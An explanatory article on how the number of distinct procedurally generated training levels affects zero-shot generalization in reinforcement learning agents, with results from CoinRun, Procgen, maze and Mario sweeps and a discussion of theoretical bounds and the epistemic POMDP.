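# Number of distinct training environments and generalization in reinforcement learning agents

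## What is a distinct training environment, and how is generalization measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Generalization is the agent's ability to do well in situations it did not encounter during training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that has mastered ten levels of a video game often fails badly on the eleventh. Generalization depends heavily on how many different levels the agent trained on, and researchers have studied this effect mostly in small video games, where a computer can produce as many levels as an experiment needs.

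The literature uses "environment" loosely, so it helps to distinguish environments from levels. An environment is a game or family of tasks with fixed rules, such as CoinRun, a platform game built by Cobbe and colleagues. A level is one instance of that game, with its own layout and obstacles. When researchers who work on games report the number of distinct training environments, they are nearly always counting levels.

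### How an agent learns

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes in full a reinforcement learning set-up based on the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. At each timestep, about a fifteenth of a second of play, the agent receives an observation, a colour image of the screen. It then chooses an action, a combination of buttons on the console. The agent receives a reward for progress to the right, scaled to total 9,000 points over the whole level, with a bonus of up to 1,000 for finishing quickly. An episode is one attempt at a level, and it ends when Sonic reaches the finish, loses a life, or runs out of time after 4,500 timesteps, roughly five minutes.

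The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written π(a|s): the probability of taking action a in situation s. In this research the policy is a neural network, with screen pixels going in and button probabilities coming out. Training aims to raise the policy's expected return, the total reward that it collects in an episode. Usually a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later:

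return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In CoinRun, the only reward is a coin at the end of the level, which an optimal agent takes between 50 and 500 timesteps to reach. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, a coin reached at step 50 is worth about 95% of its undiscounted value, and one reached at step 500 about 61%.

Most of these experiments train the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent plays for a while with its current policy, estimates for each action how much better or worse things went than expected (the advantage, Â), and then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so. A clip keeps each update small. For one decision, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*, write it, PPO maximizes

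min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ),

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one and ε is a small number, 0.2 in their runs. Once a good action has become a fifth more probable, pushing it further gains nothing until the agent has collected new experience.

PPO optimizes the agent's return only on the training levels. A policy that has memorized the right buttons for each of those levels meets this objective as well as one that has learned to play the game.

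### Why researchers began to hold levels back

For years the standard test could not distinguish those two policies. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a common platform built on hundreds of Atari 2600 games and reported results on more than 55 of them. The platform tested whether one learning method could handle many games, but researchers trained and scored each agent on the same game.

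A high score obtained this way can be misleading. The Atari games were deterministic, so the same button presses always produced the same result, and a fixed list of them could score very well. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) recall Brute, an algorithm that searches for such lists without looking at the screen. In one early comparison, it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. Researchers responded by adding randomness. Some made the console occasionally repeat the previous action ("sticky actions"), and others started each test from a slightly different point. Zhang and colleagues tried these remedies on agents in computer-generated mazes. They found that the agents could still overfit, meaning that they did well on the mazes they had practised and poorly on others, and that the added randomness did not reliably reveal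 the problem.

Nichol and colleagues called testing agents in their training environments "training on the test set". This is a basic error in the rest of machine learning, where researchers score a model on data kept out of its training. The Sonic benchmark from Nichol and colleagues has 58 levels from three Sonic games and reserves 11 of them for testing. The test levels mostly reuse objects and textures from the training levels in new layouts.

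The Sonic benchmark still only partly separated training from testing. An agent could play each test level for a million timesteps, about 18 hours of game time, and keep learning as it played, with its score averaged over the whole period. The score therefore reflected both what the agent had learned before the test and how fast it learned the new level. Prior training helped PPO, which scored about 3,128 after practising on the training levels and 1,489 without that practice, while human players reached 7,438. But the games had a fixed number of levels, so Sonic could not be used to test the effect of training on 5,000.

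### A game as a family of levels

Procedural generation removes that limit. An algorithm builds each level from a seed, a number that determines its pseudo-random choices, so the same seed always yields the same level. In CoinRun, the seed first sets the difficulty, from 1 to 3, and then the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 such games.

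The mathematics for a family of levels predates these benchmarks. A single level is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for rewards, and a starting point. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, added a context, a hidden quantity that stays fixed for an episode and alters the dynamics or the rewards. They had websites in mind, where a visitor's age or location shapes how the visitor responds. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the model to game levels and write it as

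M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c)).

- C is the set of contexts. In a procedurally generated game a context c is a level's seed.
- p(c) is the distribution over levels, that is, how likely each one is to come up.
- S′ is the set of states within a level, such as the positions of the character and the monsters, and p(s′|c) gives the state in which an episode on level c begins.
- A is the set of actions.
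- T, the transition function, gives the probability of each next state after an action. It can never change c in the middle of an episode.
- R is the reward function.
- O is the set of possible observations, and φ turns the current state and level into the observation that the agent receives.

The whole tuple describes one environment, such as all of CoinRun. Fixing c gives a single level. The agent sees the image φ produces but not the seed, so it has to infer from the screen what kind of level it is in. The same model also applies well beyond platform games. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context is a physical property such as gravity or friction, which is also hidden from the agent.

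The number of seeds can overstate the number of distinct levels, because different seeds can produce identical levels. Chen and colleagues checked a standard version of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, and found that its 65,535 training seeds gave only 21,495 distinct boards. Of the 124 distinct boards in the test set, 104 also occurred in the training pool. When they retested their agents on 1,024 boards with no exact match in training, success rates fell by 4.7 to 7.9 percentage points. Memorization may not explain all of that drop, since the filter rejected 4,828 of 5,881 candidate boards and so favoured boards that the generator rarely produces. Cobbe and colleagues consider repeats unlikely in CoinRun, which has 2³² possible seeds, about 4.3 billion. The large number of seeds makes repeated seeds unlikely, but two different seeds could still build the same level.

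### The generalization gap

To measure generalization, researchers draw N random seeds and generate a level from each. The agent trains on these levels, with one picked at random at the start of each episode. After a fixed amount of training, they freeze the network and record its average return on new levels generated from seeds outside the training set. This test is zero-shot, meaning the network gets no further training on the new levels, though an agent with memory may still adjust its behaviour within an episode. Cobbe and colleagues ran this experiment on CoinRun with training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and also trained one agent on an unlimited supply of levels. They averaged each score over 10,000 episodes and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets.

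Write R(π, M|C) for the expected return of policy π when the levels come only from the set C. Kirk and colleagues then define the generalization gap as

GenGap(π) = R(π, M|C_train) − R(π, M|C_test).

Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and there is no discount. An agent that collects the coin in 95% of its episodes on training levels and 70% on unseen levels has average returns of 9.5 and 7.0, a gap of 2.5. A second agent that collects it in 60% of episodes on both has a gap of zero but performs worse on unseen levels. A policy that presses buttons at random also has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the score on unseen levels as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. The gap shows whether a poor score on unseen levels comes from failure to learn the game at all or from learning that does not carry over to new levels, which the score alone does not show.

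### Levels and timesteps

N is the number of distinct training levels. It can vary independently of the amount of play, which researchers count in timesteps. Cobbe and colleagues trained every CoinRun agent for 256 million timesteps regardless of N, so that any difference in the results would come from the variety of levels and not from extra practice.

OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the same experiment, puts an average episode at 100 timesteps and the total at roughly two million episodes. Spread over 100 levels, that is about 20,000 attempts at each. Over 16,000 levels it is about 125, and with an unlimited supply the agent meets every level exactly once. (OpenAI states that agents with fixed sets see each level "thousands to millions of times", which fits the count of timesteps per level, 16,000 to 2.56 million, better than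 the count of attempts.)

Training longer on the same levels improves generalization less than training on more levels. Nichol and colleagues trained one policy on all the Sonic training levels for hundreds of millions of timesteps, but its zero-shot score on the test levels barely rose after the first few million. When the policy also practiced for a million timesteps on each test level, its test scores stopped improving after about 50 million timesteps of joint training, although its training scores kept rising.

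Too little training can also distort the measurement, because the gap between training and test scores can nearly disappear before agents have finished learning. On CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant of CoinRun with many coins per level, Cobbe and colleagues' agents had not finished learning after 2 billion timesteps. With unlimited training levels, the gap was almost zero at that point and the score was about 16, but longer training raised the score to about 20.

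### New levels and new kinds of level

In all these protocols, the training and test levels come from the same generator, so the test levels are new samples from the same distribution. Kirk and colleagues distinguish this from testing on a shifted distribution, where the test levels differ systematically from anything the generator produced in training. The standard practical example of such a shift is a robot that learns in simulation and then has to work in a real building.

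Some shifted tests are harder than others. Suppose a researcher can set gravity and friction directly, and trains an agent on low gravity with any friction and on high gravity with low friction only. High gravity with high friction is then a new combination of familiar values. Gravity stronger than any in training is a harder test, because the agent has to extrapolate. A generator that accepts only a seed allows neither test. Kirk and colleagues point out that with such a generator, a researcher can vary only the number of training levels. This makes it useful for measuring the effect of N, and it is also why so much of the evidence concerns new levels from the training distribution.

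The generalization gap is harder to interpret under a distribution shift, since the test levels may be harder or easier than the training levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single human-designed level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than a random policy on other human-designed levels and on computer-generated ones. The result on the generated levels reflects both the tiny training set and the change in the kind of level, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

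A test on the same distribution also cannot reveal a flaw that the training and test levels share. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned only to run right and dodge obstacles can score as well on unseen levels as one that has learned to fetch the coin. Only a shifted test, with the coin somewhere else, can distinguish the two. If an agent then runs skilfully past the coin, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

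## How many levels must an agent train on before it does well on new ones?

In the games researchers have measured, agents usually need to train on thousands of levels before they do well on new ones, and in one maze game they need tens of thousands. The number depends on the game, the network and what counts as doing well. An agent may begin to handle unseen levels after training on a few hundred, but closing the generalization gap takes many more. In at least one game, the score on unseen levels kept rising long after the gap had closed.

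### An early count in mazes

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues made one of the first counts of how many levels an agent needs, using their computer-generated mazes. The agent moves through a grid, seeking objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative ones. The maximum total reward in any maze is 2.1, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 if it runs out of time. The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on held-out mazes.

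The best agents reached the maximum score on their training mazes, however many there were. On unseen mazes of the simplest type, agents with a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image) averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. Zhang and colleagues expect an untrained agent to score below zero too. Each figure averages only the three agents with the best training scores, so it leaves out weaker runs. Scores on unseen mazes were lower in the two harder maze types.

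A thousand mazes were nearly enough here. Other games needed far more.

### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues deliberately made CoinRun simple. Given enough levels and training, their agents learn to play nearly all of its levels well, so a failure on new levels is unlikely to mean that the game is too hard for them. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between the character and the coin. An episode ends when the character touches an obstacle and dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. The agent sees a 64×64-pixel colour image centred on the character. Two squares in a corner of the image encode the character's speed, which a single still image would not otherwise show.

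The researchers ran the sweep described earlier, from 100 levels to an unlimited supply, with two networks. Nature-CNN has three convolutional layers and was a common choice for Atari games, and IMPALA-CNN is deeper. Since the coin is the only reward, the scores below are the percentage of episodes in which the agent collected it. Each gap is the difference between the unrounded scores.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | Gap | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen | Gap |
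|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
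| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The number of training levels an agent needs depends on its network. With 100 levels, both networks solved their training levels almost every time and failed on a third of the new ones. At 4,000 levels, the deeper network, IMPALA-CNN, scored within two points of its training score on new levels, while Nature-CNN was still almost twelve points short of its own. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that substantial overfitting occurs below 4,000 levels and remains noticeable at 16,000. This fits Nature-CNN, but IMPALA-CNN's gap at 16,000 levels is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.7 points).

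The bottom row shows how noisy these scores are. An agent with an unlimited supply of levels almost never sees the same one twice, so its training and test scores measure the same thing, but for Nature-CNN they differ by 0.8 points. Averaging over 10,000 episodes leaves each score with a standard error of at most half a point. Scores vary more between runs. For IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 1,000 levels, the standard deviation of scores on unseen levels was 2.2 points.

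Solving two thirds of new levels after training on 100 may also be a weaker result than it seems. As a baseline for a later version of CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent with its view of the screen blanked out. It earned about 5 out of 10 points, which means it reached the coin in roughly half of its episodes. The two versions differ, so the comparison is rough, but an agent could probably achieve much of the 66.6% without seeing the screen.

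IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 16,000 levels scored almost as well on unseen levels as on their training levels, even though they had played each training level more than a hundred times. Training on an unlimited supply of levels instead raised the score on unseen levels by only half a point, so agents did not need constantly new levels to generalize.

### Mazes with a limited view, and levels with many coins

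Cobbe and colleagues repeated the procedure in two more games, with three runs per set. Both games require the agent to remember where it has been, so the team added an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries information from one timestep to the next, to IMPALA-CNN.

In RandomMazes, the agent has 500 timesteps to find the goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. It sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. As before, training lasted 256 million timesteps and scores are percentages.

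| Training levels | Training score | Unseen-level score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
| 2,000 | 93.6 | 74.1 | 19.5 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 15.2 |
| 8,000 | 98.5 | 83.3 | 15.1 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 5.6 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| 256,000 | 99.0 | 99.2 | −0.2 |
| Unlimited | 98.8 | 99.4 | −0.5 |

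With 16,000 training levels, the same basic network nearly closed the generalization gap in CoinRun, but its gap on mazes was still 11.7 points. The gap fell below one point only with 64,000 training mazes. Even then, the agent saw each maze at least eight times on average. Training lasted 256 million timesteps, and episodes were at most 500 timesteps long, so there were at least 512,000 episodes.

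In Zhang and colleagues' mazes, by contrast, 1,000 levels were nearly enough, so a count from one game may not carry over to another, even one with the same name. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the difficulty in their mazes. They note that having to recall past experience creates a generalization problem that CoinRun lacks, and they doubt that an LSTM is the right tool for it. The two maze studies also differ in their learning algorithms and tasks, so comparing them cannot show how much memory contributes.

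In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered across platforms in a level that is larger than CoinRun's and patrolled by monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The game is much harder than CoinRun, so the researchers trained each agent for 2 billion timesteps.

| Training levels | Training score | Unseen-level score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 | 11.82 |
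| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 | 6.42 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 | 1.45 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 | 0.33 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 | 0.02 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 | 0.09 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 | −0.03 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 | 0.07 |

The gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels is close to zero once agents train on about 6,400 levels, but training on more levels still raises the score on unseen ones. Agents with an unlimited supply of levels scored 40% higher on unseen levels than agents with 6,400, even though the gap was close to zero for both. Researchers who stopped adding levels once the gap had closed would have missed most of that gain.

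### Procgen: the same sweep in sixteen games

Three games from one research group are weak evidence for a general claim. In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues expanded the set to sixteen games, including CoinRun. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open matching locks and reach a gem. In BigFish, a small fish grows by eating smaller ones, and in StarPilot, a scrolling shooter, the player dodges enemy fire. The generator varies each level's layout and artwork, and where and when objects appear.

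For each game, the researchers built training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They trained agents on each set with PPO for 200 million timesteps, with four runs per set, and tested them on held-out levels. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted to the small sets. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on held-out ones.

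That figure is well below the 64,000 of RandomMazes, even though one of the sixteen games, Maze, builds its mazes with the same algorithm and in the same range of sizes. In Procgen's Maze, the agent sees the whole maze by default. This fits the suspicion that RandomMazes required so many levels because the agent had a limited view and needed memory, though the two experiments also used somewhat different networks and amounts of training.

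The same researchers give a lower figure in *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the OpenAI post that released the benchmark. They write that in every game, agents must train on 500 to 1,000 levels before they can generalize to new ones. Scores on new levels begin to improve appreciably in that range, but in the most demanding games they don't catch up with the training scores until 10,000 levels.

The lower figure became the standard because of computing time. One training run in one game takes about 24 GPU hours and 60 CPU core-hours. Sixteen games with four runs each take more than 1,500 GPU hours for a single training-set size, and a sweep needs several sizes. Cobbe and colleagues judged it impractical to run such sweeps regularly. They recommended training on 500 levels, which they chose to be near the point where generalization starts to take effect. For researchers with less computing power,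 they suggested an easier setting of the games with 200 training levels and 25 million timesteps, which takes about three GPU hours per run.

Studies that follow this protocol therefore train agents on few enough levels that the gap is still wide. Their scores measure how much a method can learn from few levels, but not how well it would do with many.

### Reading a score against chance

In some Procgen games, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, the gap at 500 levels is narrow only because the agents do badly on both sets of levels. Their benchmark does include a baseline for poor play, in the formula that they use to combine the sixteen games into one score. It rescales each game's return R as

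normalized return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_max is the best return that is practically achievable, or close to it, and R_min is what an agent earns when it trains without seeing the screen. For CoinRun the two constants are 10 and 5, so a return of 7.5 becomes 0.5.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) proposes using the return of a policy that presses buttons at random, on the same levels as the trained agent, as a reference point for the generalization gap. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels in eight of the games. In Heist, this gave the agents no measurable skill on new levels. They scored 2.88 on unseen levels and the random policy scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Training for 25 million timesteps raised the agents' return on the training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but did not change their return on unseen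 levels.

Keshari's experiments also show that the score depends on how the agent chooses actions at test time. It can sample an action from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. In CoinRun the scores were 5.72 and 3.57, with random play at 3.28. Keshari checked the published code of twelve Procgen projects. All eleven that tested on held-out levels used sampling for agents of this type, so their scores are at least comparable in this respect. His main experiments ran for only 8 million timesteps, about a third of the recommended training, which may explain part of the weakness he found in some games.

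### A thousand levels in a fixed order

A game can have many levels and still give the agent little variety. Cobbe and colleagues showed this by changing how the Procgen games present their levels. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved to the next one in a fixed order each time it completed a level. Any failure ended the episode and sent the agent back to the first level. This roughly imitates how agents train on Atari games.

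In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training scores rose as if they were learning to play. When the researchers shuffled the order of the levels at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

The sequence of levels was unlimited, but agents rarely got past the twentieth in any game. Every episode took them back through the opening levels, so they practiced those by far the most. Only the levels an agent actually plays count toward generalization, and here there were about twenty at most. The sweeps described above avoid this problem by drawing a level at random for every episode.

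### Why training scores can rise with more levels

Adding training levels can raise an agent's training score, whereas in most of machine learning a larger training set is harder to fit and the training score falls. Nature-CNN followed the usual pattern in CoinRun over most of the range tested, dropping from 99.5% on 100 training levels to 88.9% on 8,000. In CoinRun-Platforms the training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as the set grew from 100 levels to 1,600, then climbed to 16.0 with unlimited levels. In RandomMazes it rose from 92% at 1,000 levels to 99% at 16,000. Cobbe and colleagues also found that training scores rose past some threshold number of levels in many of the Procgen games.

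They attribute it to an implicit curriculum. The generators produce both easy and hard levels, and an agent can use skills it learns on the easy levels in the hard ones. On average, a third of CoinRun levels have the lowest difficulty. When an agent stumbles on the coin in one of these levels, it receives a reward, and PPO makes the actions that led there more probable. The agent can then run and jump further into harder levels, where it reaches more coins and learns from those too. CoinRun-Platforms has no difficulty setting, but some of its levels are still far easier than others.

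Cobbe and colleagues argue that the rise occurs because agents trained on more levels are more likely to learn skills that work across those levels, so practice on one improves play on the others. An agent that has learned separate responses for each level gets no such help. The easy levels alone cannot explain the rise, because a set of 100 levels has easy ones too.

Training on more levels should help most where rewards are hard to find, and there is some evidence for that. In each of eight Procgen games, PPO agents trained for 200 million timesteps on a single very difficult level scored an average of zero. Random play on such a level almost never reaches a reward, so PPO has nothing to reinforce. The same algorithm makes good progress when it trains on the full variety of levels.

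This shows that a varied supply of levels can make an intractable problem tractable. It is weaker evidence about the rising scores, because the researchers chose those levels for their difficulty and compared one level with the full distribution, while the rise occurs between sets of thousands. Cobbe and colleagues did not run a sharper test, which would compare two large training sets, one with the usual mix of difficulties and one in which all the levels are equally hard.

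### Sweeps since 2024

Few researchers have repeated a sweep on this scale. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) did so in *Stack more levels*, using Super Mario Bros. levels from a generator trained with reinforcement learning. They trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 others. The "runner" agent was rewarded only for reaching new stretches of a level and for finishing it. The "killer" was also rewarded for defeating enemies, and the "collector" was also rewarded for picking up coins and power-ups. The table gives the percentage of unseen levels that each agent won.

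| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

As in the earlier sweeps, agents generally did better when trained on more levels. In a statistical model fitted to the results, each tenfold increase in levels multiplied the odds of winning by between 2.8 and 4.3, depending on the agent. Past 10,000 levels, the runner levelled off, the collector kept improving and the killer got worse. Arimura and colleagues concluded that there is no single point at which more levels stop helping.

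They suggest that the killer's decline may come from their fixed training budget. With 50,000 levels the agent visits each one less often, and fighting enemies, which is riskier than running past them, may take more practice to learn reliably. Fewer visits per level cannot be the whole explanation, because the CoinRun agents that did best met each level only once. It is more plausible that the agent had too little total training to learn a harder style of play, which would also fit the slow learning in CoinRun-Platforms. A longer run on the 50,000 levels would settle the question, but none is reported.

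The win rates are also more generous than CoinRun's, because Arimura and colleagues counted a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeded. If every level were equally hard, an agent that won only 18% of its attempts would pass 86% of levels under that rule. They kept only test levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies, and do not mention applying this condition to the training levels. They also report no scores on the training levels, so their results show how the ability to win unseen levels grows with the number of training levels, but not how large the generalization gap was for any number of them.

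Experiments with a handful of levels give the results one would expect from the larger sweeps. In *Reinforcement Learning for High-Level Strategic Control in Tower Defense Games* (2024), agents that trained on 5, 10 or 20 levels did worse on unseen levels than agents that had trained on each of those levels separately. The paper suggests that each level may need its own strategy, which does not transfer. That may be true of the game, but twenty levels are too few to show it, since agents overfit CoinRun even with 100 training levels that share a strategy. In an older study, *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, training on four human-designed Zelda levels instead of one improved agents' scores on other levels only marginally.

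The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a sweep modelled on the Procgen one, with 20 runs per point and tests on out-of-distribution tasks. Its planning agent, Skipper, and a baseline without Skipper's planning method both improved consistently with more training tasks. When trained on a single task, Skipper did poorly even on that task. The thesis attributes this to the design of the planner, which has to learn to separate what is fixed within a task from what changes, and one task probably gives it nothing to compare.

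Robotics researchers have begun to vary the number of robot bodies in the same way. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025), agents were trained on 25, 50, 75 or 100 differently built simulated robots, then tested on unfamiliar ones. A network with memory beat one without it at every size, and its lead widened as the number of training robots grew. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) links more training bodies to better control of unseen ones. It proposes about a thousand bodies as a reasonable scale for studying the question; most earlier collections had a hundred or fewer. For language models that operate software tools, *Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978, with diminishing gains after the first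 500. Those environments are whole task settings, not levels of one game, so the counts are not comparable with CoinRun's.

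## Why does an agent memorize a small set of levels?

With only a few training levels, many policies can earn a near-perfect score, including some that would fail on other levels, and PPO's objective does not favour the ones that generalize. The same problem arises in all machine learning from small samples. Reinforcement learning adds two more problems: an agent must keep acting after it has misread a new level, and the usual algorithms also train it to predict how much reward is still to come.

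### How far a training score can mislead

Suppose a researcher draws N levels independently and scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. For a policy π, let R̂(π) be its average expected return on those N levels, and R(π) its average over every level that the generator can make. If the researcher fixes π before drawing the levels, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

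P( |R̂(π) − R(π)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

Training works in the opposite order. The algorithm picks a policy because it scored well on these particular levels, and the best of many candidates may owe its score to luck. If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads. To allow for this, the inequality has to hold for every policy that training could have picked. Let Π be the set of those policies, and suppose that it is finite. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the chance that any policy in Π has a gap above ε is at most 2|Π| exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π satisfies

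gap ≤ √( ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2N) ).

If ln|Π| = 100, which means about 10⁴³ policies, and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 100 + ln 40, or about 103.7. The bound on the gap is then about 0.32 with 500 levels and 0.07 with 10,000. Halving the bound takes four times as many levels. For a single policy fixed in advance, the bound with 500 levels would be about 0.06. The rest of the 0.32 comes from choosing among so many policies after seeing the levels.

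N in this formula counts levels, and extra attempts at the same levels do not raise it. If an agent with a fixed policy plays each of N levels K times, the variance of its average return is

σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NK),

where σ_b² is the variance in expected return from one level to another and σ_w² is the average variance between attempts at the same level. More play raises K, which shrinks only the second term. The CoinRun agents with 100 levels attempted each one about 20,000 times. That made the second term negligible and left the first where it would have been after a single attempt at each.

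### Why the bound is useless for real networks

A neural network on a computer also belongs to a finite class, since each parameter can take only a limited number of values, but the class is enormous. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) puts IMPALA-CNN, the deeper of the two CoinRun networks, at about 622,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, ln|Π| is about 13.8 million, and the bound for 10,000 levels is 26. No gap can exceed 1 when returns lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative until N passes roughly 6.9 million levels. The same network needed only thousands of levels in CoinRun.

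The measured gap also shrinks faster than the formula suggests. Going from 500 to 2,000 CoinRun levels should halve the gap, but it fell from 18.9 points to 6.9, and then to 0.8 at 8,000 levels. This does not contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit, but it does mean that the bound leaves out most of what determines how a trained network behaves, most importantly which of its many possible policies training tends to reach.

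A finer measure replaces the count of policies with the Rademacher complexity of the class. Give each of the m training levels a random sign, plus or minus, and look for the policy whose returns best match the signs, high on the plus levels and low on the minus levels. If the class contains a good match for almost any pattern of signs, it has the capacity to memorize. Song and colleagues cite a bound of this kind,

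gap ≤ Rad_m + O(√(ln(1/δ)/m)),

where Rad_m is the average quality of the best match. If every policy in the class earned the same return on every level, Rad_m would be zero.

This describes memorization well but has not yet produced usable numbers for neural networks. Song and colleagues tested several standard complexity estimates, based on the size of a network's weights, on a simple control problem. Adding layers narrowed the measured gap between training and test performance, but the estimates grew. They concluded that such estimates are too loose for reinforcement learning.

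### A wrong guess, repeated

The argument so far would apply equally to an image classifier. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, found a difficulty that arises only when an agent acts more than once. They turned image classification into a game. In each episode, the agent sees a picture from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images in ten categories, and has to name its category. A correct answer ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong answer gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 times.

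In one experiment, an agent learned to name 10,000 training pictures using DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The agent usually named new pictures correctly too. When it got one wrong, it repeated that answer at every remaining step, because its policy depended only on the picture, which had not changed.

Suppose an agent's first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. If it keeps repeating that guess, it loses 20 points on each of the other pictures, for an average return of −2.0. If it guesses at random among all ten categories after the first mistake, the average is about −0.9. If it guesses at random among only the categories it hasn't tried, the average is −0.5. Ghosh and colleagues compared these three strategies, except that the third tried categories in order of estimated probability. DQN, which repeats its guess,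 did worst on new pictures. All three scored the same on the training pictures because the first guess is right there. The agent therefore gets no practice during training at recovering from a mistake.

Their explanation rests on what a limited training set leaves open. Many different games agree with everything the agent saw in training and differ on levels it did not see. Write P(M|D) for the probability, given the training data D, that M is the true game. On a new level the agent in effect plays a game drawn from P(M|D), without knowing which. That makes the problem a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part is knowledge that the agent lacks. They prove that if the agent's prior beliefs about possible games are correct, a policy's expected return at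 test time equals its return in this POMDP:

J_po(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M|D).

This hidden information differs from the hidden seed of a game level. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats the two together, but the clothing game has only the first kind. The picture fully determines its category, so nothing in the game itself is hidden. The agent is uncertain only because 10,000 examples were not enough for it to learn exactly how pictures map to categories.

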